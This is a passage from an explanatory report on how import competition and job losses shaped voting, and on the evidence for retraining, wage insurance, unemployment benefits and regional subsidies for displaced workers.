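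Colantone and Stanig argue that displaced workers support even parties that often want lower taxes and a smaller welfare state because many of these workers no longer expect the government to make up for what they lose. A textile worker who thinks he will never get decent benefits or retraining might prefer a party that promises to keep foreign textiles out.

### Displaced workers and their neighbors

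Ballots are secret, so nobody can link a worker's pay records to his vote. Regional results could come from displaced workers, their neighbors or both.

A rough calculation suggests that displaced workers alone did not produce the shift toward Republicans after NAFTA. By 2000 the most exposed counties had lost about 1.8 to 3.4 jobs for every 100 residents, relative to the least exposed. If 35 of every 100 residents vote, a 4.4-point shift means that about 1.5 of those 35 voters changed sides. Only about half of adults vote in such an election, so the lost jobs correspond to 0.9 to 1.7 voters. To account for the whole shift, nearly all of them would have had to switch from Democrat to Republican, and some were Republicans already. More people lost a job at some point than the net fall in jobs shows, so displaced workers could explain more of the shift than this calculation suggests, but probably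 not all of it.

Surveys also suggest that import competition affects the political views of people whose own jobs are not at risk. Colantone and Stanig used a survey of 31,409 British people taken just before the referendum. Living in a more exposed region made people more likely to favor Leave, and the effect was about as large for service workers, whose jobs Chinese imports did not threaten. The researchers found much the same in their European data, even among public employees. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, meaning that people respond to the economy around them and not only to their own finances. For example, a teacher might vote differently after shops on her street close.

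Using an American survey that interviewed the same people in 1992 and 1994, Choi and colleagues found that those who wanted more protection from imports in 1992 were more likely to have moved toward the Republicans by 1994. This shift need not reflect job loss, because many people who had never worked in a factory also opposed free trade.

Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig showed in 2021 that people's own prospects matter too, using data on industrial robots in 13 western European countries. A person's current job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, given traits such as age, sex and education. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing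 robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right. Comparing whole regions hid some of these effects, because some people in a region that adopts robots gain while others lose.

Sirus Dehdari's 2022 study of Sweden uses the layoff notices that employers must file before large cuts. Each notice given to a low-skilled, Swedish-born worker was associated with 0.17 to 0.45 extra votes for the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party. If only the workers changed their votes, between one in six and almost one in two switched to the party. If spouses and coworkers also reacted, the share was lower, but election results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In survey data, low-skilled people who feared losing their jobs were also more likely to support the party, while high-skilled people with the same fear were not.

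### Status threat and cultural change

The political scientist Diana Mutz made the best-known case against the economic explanation in 2018. She used a survey that questioned the same group of about 1,200 Americans before the 2012 and 2016 elections. Changes in people's own finances had little to do with whether they moved toward Donald Trump. The shift was more closely related to their views on trade, China and immigration, and to a preference for keeping some social groups above others.

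Mutz called the cause "status threat." In her account, white Americans felt their position slipping as the country became more diverse, and many Americans felt the country was losing its dominance to China. One strength of her evidence is that she followed the same people over time, so lasting differences between them, such as upbringing, cannot easily explain the result.

Other facts support a cultural explanation. Radical-right parties have done well in rich countries with low unemployment and generous benefits, including Switzerland and Norway. Wright notes that Black southerners did not become Republicans after NAFTA, though many lived in the same exposed counties as white people who did. If job loss alone pushed voters to the right, both groups should have moved.

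The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalyzed Mutz's data in the same year and argued that the data could not rule out economic interests as an explanation. Mutz counted opposition to trade with China as evidence of status threat, but a furniture worker who gives that answer may be worried about American prestige, his job or both.

Her survey also began late, since the China shock was largely over by 2010. A man who lost his factory job in 2004 and never recovered might report no change in his finances between 2012 and 2016. In the American regions exposed to imports, about four-fifths of the shift toward Fox News had happened by 2008. If voters respond to their town's decline, questions about their own finances would also miss that effect.

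Many Leave voters named immigration as a reason for their choice, yet Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, found that regions with more immigrants, or more recent arrivals, did not vote more for Leave. One exception was that Leave did better where more immigrants had come from countries that had recently joined the EU. Hostility to immigration was stronger where Chinese imports had grown. Colantone and Stanig conclude that voters made immigrants a scapegoat for economic decline. That goes further than the evidence, because many people object to immigration nationally even if few immigrants live near them.

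### How economic loss and cultural reaction combine

Studies that treat economic loss and hostility to immigrants as rival explanations can mislead if one causes the other. Suppose factory closures move 10 of a town's 100 voters to the radical right, 8 of them because the closures first made them hostile to immigrants. A researcher who compares only people with the same views on immigration will attribute 2 of those moves to the closures, even though the closures caused all 10. Researchers can also overstate the role of economic loss, because people who already dislike immigration may describe their local economy as worse than it is.

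People's cultural views can also affect which party they support after job losses. In the 1980s many southern textile workers agreed with Republicans about abortion and guns but voted Democratic, partly because Democrats were more willing to restrict imports. They lost that reason when President Clinton, a Democrat, championed NAFTA. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the NAFTA study, reports that the shift away from Democrats was larger among social conservatives and among white people, especially men and those without a college degree.

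Economists have proposed several explanations for why job losses might strengthen such divisions. A town with fewer jobs collects less tax while more residents need help, so groups may compete for the remaining money. People may also start to think of themselves less as workers and more as members of a nation or an ethnic group. Politicians can encourage this by campaigning on divisive issues. Autor and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, but all of them are consistent with the opposite reactions of white-majority and other counties.

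The European results are similar. In Sweden, layoff notices raised support for the radical right more where many low-skilled immigrants lived. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to robots was still associated with radical-right support after they adjusted for nativism, status threat and traditional values, and that these attitudes changed how strongly people reacted to it. Economic loss seems to have turned more people against established parties, while identity and local politics influenced which alternatives they chose.

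### Whether help softens the reaction

If people turn to protectionist parties because they expect no help, helping them should make them less likely to do so. Researchers can test this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, because officials approved some groups of workers who applied and rejected others.

Equitable Growth summarizes three studies that used these decisions. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs. The reaction was stronger in areas where officials had denied a larger share of applicants. Using 25 years of data, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that requests for tariffs were less likely to come from counties with more approved petitions, while denied petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Trump's 2016 vote share was slightly smaller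 in counties with higher approval rates, in both the Republican primary and the general election.

All three results agree, but they may not show that aid itself calmed voters. Being refused aid could make people angrier than never having applied, and the gap between approved and denied areas would then overstate the benefit of aid. Counties with high approval rates may also differ in other ways. For example, a strong union can help workers write a convincing petition and also persuade them to vote Democratic. Margalit did rule out bias from officials denying more petitions in Democratic areas.

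The program was also too small to have prevented most of the backlash. Choi and colleagues' most generous estimate is that petitions covered about 5 percent of the jobs lost to NAFTA in the most exposed counties.

Giuseppe Albanese, Guglielmo Barone and Guido de Blasio studied a larger source of money, EU funds for poorer regions. They compared Italian municipalities on either side of the border between regions that qualified for the most generous funding and regions that did not. In the 2013 election, populist parties did worse on the side that received more. This comparison is more convincing than one between northern and southern Italy because towns a few miles apart usually have similar economies and cultures. But the regions also have different governments, whose other policies might have affected the vote.

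Taking help away appears to have the opposite effect. After 2010 the British government cut many welfare benefits to reduce its deficit. Beatty and Fothergill, who had earlier counted the hidden unemployed in the coalfields, estimated how much each district would lose. In Blackpool, the worst-hit district, the estimated loss was more than £900 a year per working-age adult. Using these estimates, the economist Thiemo Fetzer found in a 2019 study that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, rose more where the cuts were larger. He concluded that Remain could have won the referendum without the cuts.

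Districts with larger cuts were also poorer and had lost more industry, so they might have turned toward the party anyway. But Fetzer found that weak local economies became closely linked to the party's support only after the cuts began, although many had been in decline for decades. He also followed individuals in a survey and found that social housing tenants whose benefits the government cut because they had a spare bedroom became more likely to support the party. Other changes after 2010, such as rising immigration and the party's growing publicity, could still account for part of the link.

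Fetzer's findings are compatible with the research on Chinese imports. Areas that lost their factories had more people on benefits, so they lost more when the government cut benefits. Part of what looks like a delayed reaction to imports may therefore be a reaction to austerity.

A trial would provide clearer evidence than any of these comparisons. A government could hold a lottery among 1,000 laid-off workers, give half of them extra help and later ask all of them how they voted. Because chance would decide who got help, the two groups would be similar in prior politics, unions and local history. Such a trial would still not measure the reactions of neighbors, who seem to account for much of the change. To include them, the government would have to choose whole towns by lottery, and would need many towns to detect a shift of one or two points in the vote.

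## Trials and evaluations of help for displaced workers

Governments have used lotteries to test several kinds of help for people out of work. These trials measured jobs and pay, not votes. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main American program for workers displaced by imports, never had such a trial because the law entitled every eligible worker to its benefits, so officials could not turn some away at random. Researchers had to use other comparisons, and they disagree about whether the program worked.

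### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to imports. A government commission rejected the idea 16 to 1, but John F. Kennedy took it up, first as a senator and then as president. Congress created the aid program in 1962 as part of a law that let him lower tariffs. On paper the program was generous, since together with unemployment insurance it could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another six months during training.

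To receive help, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Officials applied this rule strictly and, according to Equitable Growth, approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years. The first approvals came in November 1969.

Congress loosened the rule in 1974 and told officials to decide within 60 days. Between 1975 and 1981, 1.3 million workers qualified. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Congress made the largest later expansion in 2009, when it admitted service workers and offered up to two and a half years of income support during training. About 280,000 workers qualified in fiscal year 2010. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

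The program reached few of the people it was meant for. By one estimate, Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, counting those affected by imports from any country, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Those who took part got substantial help, with the government spending $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each.

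Part of the problem was that someone had to file a petition for each workplace. An investigator in Washington then had to decide whether imports had caused the layoffs, even if the factory had also bought new machines. Many workers got no help until months or years after losing their jobs, and unions came to call the program "burial insurance".

### Two evaluations that disagree

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, studied people who lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006. The research firm Mathematica led the study for the Labor Department and surveyed 2,054 participants and 1,796 other workers who had claimed unemployment insurance in the same areas. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the participants in age, schooling, past pay, time in the lost job and many other characteristics.

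Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group, and were more than twice as likely to earn a credential. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, they earned about $3,300 less than that group. Only 37 percent of those who had trained for a particular occupation were working in it. The evaluation estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, after counting lost earnings and the cost of services.

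Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, compared workers whose petitions for aid went to more and less lenient Labor Department investigators. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to which investigator had time, and some investigators approved far more than others. If two similar factories laid off workers in the same month, one petition might go to an investigator who approved eight cases in ten and the other to one who approved five in ten. The first group would have a better chance of aid for reasons unrelated to its skills or prospects, so the investigator's leniency can serve as an instrumental variable. Because some investigators specialized in certain industries, Hyman compared cases within the same industry.

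Payroll records for about 300,000 workers showed much better results than Mathematica's survey. Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without aid. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. Their annual earnings advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, though it lasted in states with longer training courses.

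The two studies probably disagree more because of the recession than because Mathematica followed workers for only four years. Many of Mathematica's trainees finished their courses in the worst of the recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. Hyman's data cover 1990 to 2011, so they include better economic times. The short follow-up cannot be the main reason, because Hyman's workers were already well ahead in the third and fourth years, when Mathematica's were still behind.

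The result also depends on the choice of comparison group. A laid-off machinist who finds a good job in three weeks has no reason to join the program, but he can still end up in Mathematica's comparison group. People who join may expect a long search, for reasons that survey data cannot fully capture. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with workers who had used up their unemployment benefits, participants were more likely to have a job at the end of the study and earned about the same. They treat this as the most favorable plausible estimate, because the offer of further aid may have led some participants to use up their benefits.

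Hyman's method handles this problem better but describes a narrower group. If a company closes a plant and moves production to Mexico, any investigator will approve the petition. An investigator's leniency matters only in borderline cases, so the $50,000 estimate applies to workers whose layoffs had no obvious link to trade. Some of them may have lost their jobs to new machines, which makes the result more useful for studying automation but less useful for judging the program's value to the workers hit hardest by imports. Most people in the sample had also earned less than $50,000 a year at rural, stand-alone factories.

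The $50,000 figure is surprisingly large because it is an average over everyone whose petition succeeded, and Hyman cites estimates that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the benefits. If the whole gain went to them, each would have gained between $110,000 and $200,000, or four to seven years of their old pay. It is hard to believe that courses leading mostly to vocational certificates had so large an effect. Perhaps more of the workers in this sample took up the aid, or perhaps the true effect is smaller. Hyman estimates a more modest return to society of 0 to 9 percent a year, after counting training costs, lost pay and the economic cost of the taxes needed.

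The two evaluations suggest that retraining helped some displaced workers, particularly when they finished it in a healthy economy. It seems to have helped older people least. In Mathematica's data, younger participants had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, while older participants stayed behind throughout. Older workers also have less time to benefit. If training costs a worker $20,000 in lost pay and then adds $3,000 a year, the worker needs almost seven years to break even, which may be worthwhile at 35 but not at 60.

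### Wage insurance

Congress added wage insurance to the program for this reason. A worker aged 50 or over could skip training, take a lower-paid job and receive half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000.

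*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Workers aged 49 and 51 should have similar prospects, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 probably comes from a rule that changes at that age.

American disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the researchers looked at workers whose petitions officials had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance, and their employment dropped at 50. The researchers subtracted this change from the jump in employment among approved workers to isolate the effect of wage insurance. The full sample covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, and the main results come from layoffs where the researchers expected many people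 to use the program.

Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect then faded, reaching zero after four years, because ineligible workers had also found work by then. Over the four years, ineligible workers earned $68,630 and eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments. The gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on which layoffs the analysis included.

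Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Workers just under 50 were out of work for nearly 18 months on average, and eligibility cut this by about three months. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance pushed people into bad jobs, which critics had feared because it pays more when the new wage is lower. Pay offers tend to fall the longer someone is unemployed, so a shorter search may have made up for workers' greater willingness to accept low pay. But the program did not help people move into growing industries, as its supporters had hoped it would.

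The program appears to have saved the government money. Wage insurance cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, but the government gained about $10,800 from higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Slightly more than half of that gain came from the lower spending on benefits, which these workers could collect for an unusually long time. The savings would be smaller for workers with the ordinary 26 weeks of benefits, although the extra taxes alone would probably cover the cost.

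A national program might work less well than this one. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for it, and employers did not know which applicants qualified. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), if most applicants qualified, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Workers who return to work sooner may also take jobs that others would have filled.

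An earlier paper, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It used records from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects on jobs and pay. But it compared workers in their early 50s with workers in their late 40s, and employment falls with age anyway, so it probably understated the effect of wage insurance.

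Canada tested a similar idea in the Earnings Supplement Project, which offered a randomly chosen group of displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of their wage loss for two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few people used the offer, and it had only modest effects. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* that most of those who missed out could not find a suitable full-time job in time. SRDC, the Canadian research organization behind the trial, reported in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* that the offer cost the government a net $1,340 per person over the first 15 months because it did not reduce unemployment benefits.

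Germany offered workers aged 50 and over who took lower-paid jobs half of their wage loss in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Researchers gave some unemployed people information about the scheme and compared them with others who did not receive it. The information made more people aware of the scheme, but hardly any more used it. Workers had to apply before starting their new job, which may have put many off. Because so few people used the scheme, the researchers could not tell whether the payments affected employment. Earlier German studies had found little effect.

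The Canadian trial has the strongest design because it assigned offers at random. But its 26-week deadline for finding a job would have excluded many of the Americans who benefited. In the American study, more than 40 percent of eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. The three studies are therefore compatible if wage insurance works only when it has few conditions, but this is a guess until a government tests it in a trial with looser rules.

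### Job-search help and general training

Programs open to all unemployed workers have been tested in better trials. The largest American trial tested services under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the main federal law on job training from 1998 to 2014. Beginning in 2011, researchers randomly divided about 35,000 job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. The first group could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also see a counselor, and the third could see a counselor and apply for training money.

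Over 30 months, people with access to a counselor earned roughly 7 to 20 percent more than those with only basic services, depending on whether the figures came from surveys or government records. The offer of training money added no measurable gain. The trial included low-income job seekers as well as displaced workers, so its averages do not apply exactly to people who lost long-held jobs.

The trial also tested the offer of money rather than training itself. Many people in the other groups found another way to pay for a course, which made the groups more alike. If the offer leads 10 more people in every 100 to train, and each of them then earns $2,000 more a year, the group's average rises by only $200, which is hard to detect. Thirty months is also a short follow-up for people who spend the first year in class.

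Simple job-search help can work quickly. In 2009, Nevada required a random group of people on unemployment benefits to attend a meeting where staff checked their eligibility and helped them plan their search. They drew benefits for about three weeks less than people who weren't required to attend, and the program cost the state little.

The economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined results from 207 evaluations around the world in 2018. They compared the average effects of different programs on the share of participants with a job:

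| Time since the program ended | Training | Job-search help | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | +2 points | +1 point | +2 points |
| 1 to 2 years | +7 points | +2 points | +5 points |
| More than 2 years | +7 points | +1 point | +9 points |

Training takes longer than job-search help to show results, but its eventual effects are larger, so short evaluations will tend to make job-search help look better. Effects were larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for older workers. The last row covers fewer studies, which may not be typical. Many of the evaluations did not use random assignment, although those that did had similar average results.

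Few studies look only at displaced workers. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington state who went to community college, and reported in 2005 that a year of classes raised long-run earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Nearly all of the benefit came from technical subjects such as health care, science and skilled trades, though people who chose those subjects may have had better prospects to begin with. Gains of 9 to 13 percent would make up for only part of a 25 percent loss in earnings.

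The choice of occupation also matters in more recent data. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study in which displaced workers earned more after public training programs, but the gain was smaller for those who had aimed for an occupation highly exposed to AI.

### Sector training and the screening of applicants

Some training organizations pick an industry with well-paid vacancies, such as health care or computer support, and design courses with local firms that are hiring. They also coach students and help with problems such as childcare and transport. Community groups in San Antonio, Texas, founded one of these programs, Project QUEST, in 1992 after the jeans maker Levi Strauss closed a factory there.

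These programs have produced some of the best results of any American training. Lawrence Katz and three colleagues reviewed the randomized trials in 2022 and found that the programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent after training ended, mainly because participants moved into better-paid occupations. In the Project QUEST trial, participants were still earning around $5,000 a year more than the control group in the ninth year.

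Results vary between providers. The WorkAdvance trial tested four organizations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma that followed much the same plan. Per Scholas, a computer-training organization in New York, raised earnings by about a quarter in the second year, while another organization had no clear effect. A government that copied the plan could therefore not count on matching the best result.

Most of these programs also screen applicants by testing their reading and mathematics and interviewing them about their motivation. They do this because a student who fails the course gains little, and employers may stop hiring from a provider that sends them weak candidates. In WorkAdvance, roughly one applicant in five passed the screening.

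The lottery took place after the interviews and tests, so the control group had passed them too, and screening does not explain the gains. But the trials don't show whether the applicants who failed would gain just as much from the same course or drop out.

Suppose a factory lays off 1,000 people and half of them apply for sector training. If one in five applicants gets in, the program trains 100. If each of them then earns $6,000 more a year, the average gain across all 1,000 is $600 a year. To help the rest, the program would have to admit people it now rejects, find many more employers with vacancies, or both. Most participants in these trials were low-income adults, many in their 20s and 30s. A 55-year-old who used to earn $30 an hour might gain little from a course that leads to a job at $20.

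Larger programs face another limit, because people who get help may take jobs from those who do not. Bruno Crépon and four colleagues tested this in a French trial of job placement help for educated young people. They randomly varied the share of job seekers who got help across 235 local areas. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of their gain came at the expense of others nearby, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial misses these losses and overstates the program's benefit, because harm to the control group widens the gap between the two groups. These losses would be worst in a town that had just lost its main employer.

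### Longer unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance reaches far more displaced workers than any of these programs. In most American states it pays part of a worker's old wage for up to 26 weeks, and Congress has usually extended that limit in recessions. Longer benefits give people more time to find a suitable job, but also reduce the pressure to return to work.

Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender measured this effect in Germany, where benefits last longer for workers above certain ages. They found in 2012 that ten extra weeks of benefits kept people out of work about one week longer, and that the effect was no larger in recessions. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas found a larger effect in Missouri, which suddenly cut benefits by 16 weeks in 2011. Their estimate implies that ten extra weeks of benefits keep people out of work about two and a half weeks longer.

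Workers do not seem to use the extra time to find much better jobs. Longer benefits slightly raised pay in the next job in Austria and slightly lowered it in Germany. Both effects were small compared with displaced workers' losses.

Unemployment benefits help most clearly by supporting household spending. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied American bank accounts and found that spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 12 percent when the benefits ran out. Families knew the end date months ahead, but most had not saved enough to prepare for it. Many were therefore relying on the benefits for necessities, including food and medical care.

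Effects on health are harder to measure. Elira Kuka compared American states as they changed their unemployment benefit rules and found that higher payments led more people to have health insurance and see a doctor. When unemployment was high, people in states with higher payments also reported better health, but they were no less likely to have specific medical conditions. Another study found that when unemployment rose, suicides increased less in American states with more generous benefits. In Austria, nine more weeks of benefits led women to use fewer opioids and antidepressants, but men did not show the same improvement.

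This evidence fits the finding that robots were less strongly linked to suicides and overdoses in states with more generous benefits. But it does not establish that longer benefits would prevent many of the deaths that follow mass layoffs. Most of the extra deaths among displaced men in Pennsylvania came long after their benefits had ended, and a few more months of payments would not have replaced decades of lower earnings.

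Economists often compare programs by dividing what recipients gain by the net cost to the government. Hyman and colleagues report that this ratio is usually between 0.4 and 1 for unemployment insurance, so each net dollar the government spends is worth 40 cents to a dollar to recipients. The ratio for training under Trade Adjustment Assistance is 2.7, based on Hyman's favorable estimates. These ratios mainly measure money, so they would miss most of the value of any lives saved.

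### How the programs compare

The effects in this table come from different groups and cover different periods, so they do not give a strict ranking. Speed means how soon help can begin after a layoff.

| Program | Size of effect | Quality of evidence | Speed | Share of displaced workers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and income support under TAA | From −$3,300 in the fourth year to +$50,000 over ten years | Moderate: two careful studies disagree | Slow, often months or years | Small: under 50,000 people a year entered training in 2004–06 |
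| Wage insurance under TAA | +$18,260 in earnings over four years | Good for people near 50, untested on a large scale | Payments start with the new job, after officials approve the layoff | Tiny: under 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible |
| Canadian earnings supplement | Modest | Randomized, but small | Payments start with the new job | Trial only, and few of those offered it used it |
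| Counseling under WIA | About +7% to +20% in earnings over 30 months | Strong: large randomized trial | Days or weeks | Potentially large, if there are enough counselors |
| Training money under WIA | No measurable gain over 30 months | Strong for the offer of money, weaker for training itself | Weeks to start, often a year or more to finish | Limited by funding |
| Sector training | +12% to +34% in earnings after training | Strong, but only for applicants who passed screening | Weeks to start, up to two years or more to finish | Small: about one applicant in five got into WorkAdvance |
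| Unemployment insurance | Prevents a drop in spending of about 12%; ten extra weeks add 1 to 2.5 weeks out of work | Strong for job search and spending, weaker for health | Usually within a month | Largest, though it excludes most self-employed people |

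## Evaluations of regional aid and negotiated closures

Training and job-search help do little for a laid-off worker if no local employer is hiring, and few of the American factory workers hit by Chinese imports moved away. Governments can instead try to bring jobs to workers, usually by paying firms to invest in struggling regions. They can also slow a closure, or negotiate its terms with employers and unions before anyone loses a job.

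### The case for aiding places

Bartik (2020) argues that helping people leave does not help those who stay, because each departure destroys further local jobs. If 100 families leave a mill town, its shops and schools lose customers and pupils, and then lay off staff. A new employer has the opposite effect. An extra job may also do more good in a distressed area than in a booming city, because it is more likely to go to someone out of work.

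The usual objection to regional aid is that it only moves jobs around. Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb concluded in 2008 that any policy favoring particular places was "as likely to reduce as to increase welfare". Firms may also take the money for investments they would have made anyway.

Job-shifting can mislead researchers as well. Suppose a grant persuades a company to build a 100-job plant in one town instead of another. The first town is 100 jobs better off and the second 100 worse off, so a researcher comparing the two would conclude that the grant created 200 jobs, when the country gained none. A good evaluation therefore has to check whether the grant reduced employment elsewhere.

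Studies of regional aid also rarely cover places that had just lost their industry to trade. Autor and colleagues note that little research has tested whether such aid reduces the harm from import competition.

### British and German investment grants

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance program paid part of the cost of investment projects, mainly in manufacturing. European Union (EU) rules determined which areas qualified and capped the government's share of the cost, at up to 35 percent in the poorest areas. In 2000 the government redrew the map to follow new EU criteria, so some areas gained or lost support because of the new criteria rather than changes in their economies. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) used these rule changes as an instrumental variable in *Some causal effects of an industrial policy*. They found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased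 manufacturing employment by 10 percent and reduced unemployment. Large companies took the money without hiring more people, so all of the growth came from small firms.

The estimated cost per job depends heavily on the method. The team's preferred regional estimate implies that abolishing the program would have eliminated 156,000 jobs, which puts the cost at about £1,850 per job. A simpler regional comparison, without the instrument, gives only 22,400 jobs at nearly £13,000 each, and an estimate based on small firms alone gives about £14,000 per job. The higher cost estimates are safer for planning, since hardly any other program has created jobs for less than £2,000 each.

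Germany's main regional subsidy, known as the GRW, paid up to half the cost of investment projects in the former East Germany. Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel (2022), in *Spillover, Efficiency and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies*, studied reforms between 1997 and 2014 that changed the maximum subsidy rate in some counties but not others. A formula based on unemployment, wages and infrastructure set each county's rate, so they could compare counties just above and just below the cutoffs.

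Cutting the subsidy rate by one percentage point lowered manufacturing employment by 1 percent after ten years, proportionally the same as the British result. For every 100 factory jobs lost, another 47 disappeared in local shops and construction firms, which did not qualify for the subsidy. Wages and population barely changed, and unemployment seems to have risen by nearly as much as employment fell.

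To test whether subsidized counties had taken jobs from their neighbors, Siegloch and colleagues repeated the analysis for whole local labor markets. If they had, the effect should have shrunk, but it stayed about the same. This test could detect little job-shifting, because most neighbors' rates changed together and only 14 percent of the variation in the reforms was between counties in the same labor market. However, the researchers also found no sign that counties up to 200 kilometers away gained when others lost their subsidies. Counties that traded heavily with the affected ones lost factory jobs too, the opposite of what job-shifting would cause.

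The estimated cost per job changes as the calculation takes in more of these effects:

| What the calculation includes | Cost per job, in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| Factory jobs in subsidized counties | $28,064 |
| Also jobs in local shops and construction | $19,142 |
| Also factory jobs in counties that trade with them | $13,301 |
| Also the weaker response of large plants | $15,112 |
| Also the economic cost of raising taxes | $22,667 |

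The published version, *Spillover, Efficiency, and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies* (Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel, 2025), puts the cost at about $19,000 per job. These figures appear to be one year's extra subsidies divided by the number of extra jobs ten years later. If the jobs last only as long as the subsidies continue, the government pays that amount for each job every year.

Grunau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from Place-Based Policies?*, compared individual workplaces that received the same German subsidy with similar unfunded workplaces across a nearby boundary where the subsidy rules changed. The funded workplaces started with about 20 employees and added about seven more than the others, a difference that remained ten years later. Each extra job cost about €25,000 in subsidies, a figure closer to a one-off price.

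Many of the new jobs went to people the subsidy was not meant to help. Commuters from other municipalities took more than half of them, so each job for a local resident cost over €50,000. Siegloch and colleagues found no change in commuting, probably because they studied counties, which are much larger than municipalities. Nearly half the new hires had been out of work. Younger and less-educated workers gained the most, so the program probably did less for displaced workers in their 50s.

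Aid may also work less well in richer regions. In a 2019 study of the same subsidy in West Germany, Matthias Brachert, Eva Dettmann and Mirko Titze found no significant effect on employment.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The British and German grants were small compared with each country's economy. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933, was a much larger effort to transform one poor farming region. It built dams, roads and a 650-mile navigation canal across 163 counties, and sold cheap electricity to attract manufacturers. In the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth about 10 percent of a typical local household's income. After 1959 Congress required the TVA's power system to pay for itself, and the subsidies nearly stopped.

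Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) region with other parts of the country, including six areas where Congress had considered similar authorities. Political infighting had blocked those plans, so the areas show roughly what might have happened without the TVA. Between 1940 and 1960, farm and factory employment both grew about 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA region. Its advantage in farm jobs disappeared once the subsidies ended, but factory employment kept growing faster for another 40 years. By 2000 the region had roughly a third more factory jobs than it would have had otherwise.

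These factory jobs may have lasted because of agglomeration, the gain in productivity when firms cluster and share suppliers, skilled workers and ideas. But a factory that moves to Tennessee strengthens the cluster there and weakens the one it leaves. Kline and Moretti estimate that an extra factory adds roughly the same gain wherever it is, so the clustering gains in the TVA region were matched by losses in the rest of the country. This strongly supports the job-shifting objection.

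The TVA still appears to have been worth its cost, because the new roads and dams made the region's factories more productive without making factories elsewhere less so. Kline and Moretti put the benefits at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion, or $1.38 in benefits for every dollar spent. This national estimate relies on a model of the whole economy, unlike their regional comparison. They do not give a cost per job. A similar program would probably achieve less in former factory towns, because they usually have good roads and electricity already.

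### Coal closures in the Ruhr and Dutch Limburg

Regional aid usually arrives after the jobs have gone. When Britain closed most of its coal mines within about ten years, many miners ended up on incapacity benefits. West Germany and the Netherlands negotiated their closures with unions and tried to attract new employers before the last mines shut. The evidence on these two countries consists of case histories without a comparison group, so it cannot show how a region such as the Ruhr would have fared without a plan, though advocates of planned transitions often cite both countries as models.

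| | Ruhr, Germany | South Limburg, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Decline from 1958, last mine closed in 2018 | Plan announced in 1965, last mine closed in 1974 |
| Early retirement | Payments until pension age, for underground miners from about 50 | Early pensions and allowances for older miners |
| Transfers | To other mines, or to new jobs after retraining | To chemical plants and new employers |
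| New universities | Bochum, Dortmund, Essen, Duisburg | Maastricht |
| New employers | Opel car plant, 1962–2014 | DAF car plant, national pension and statistics offices |
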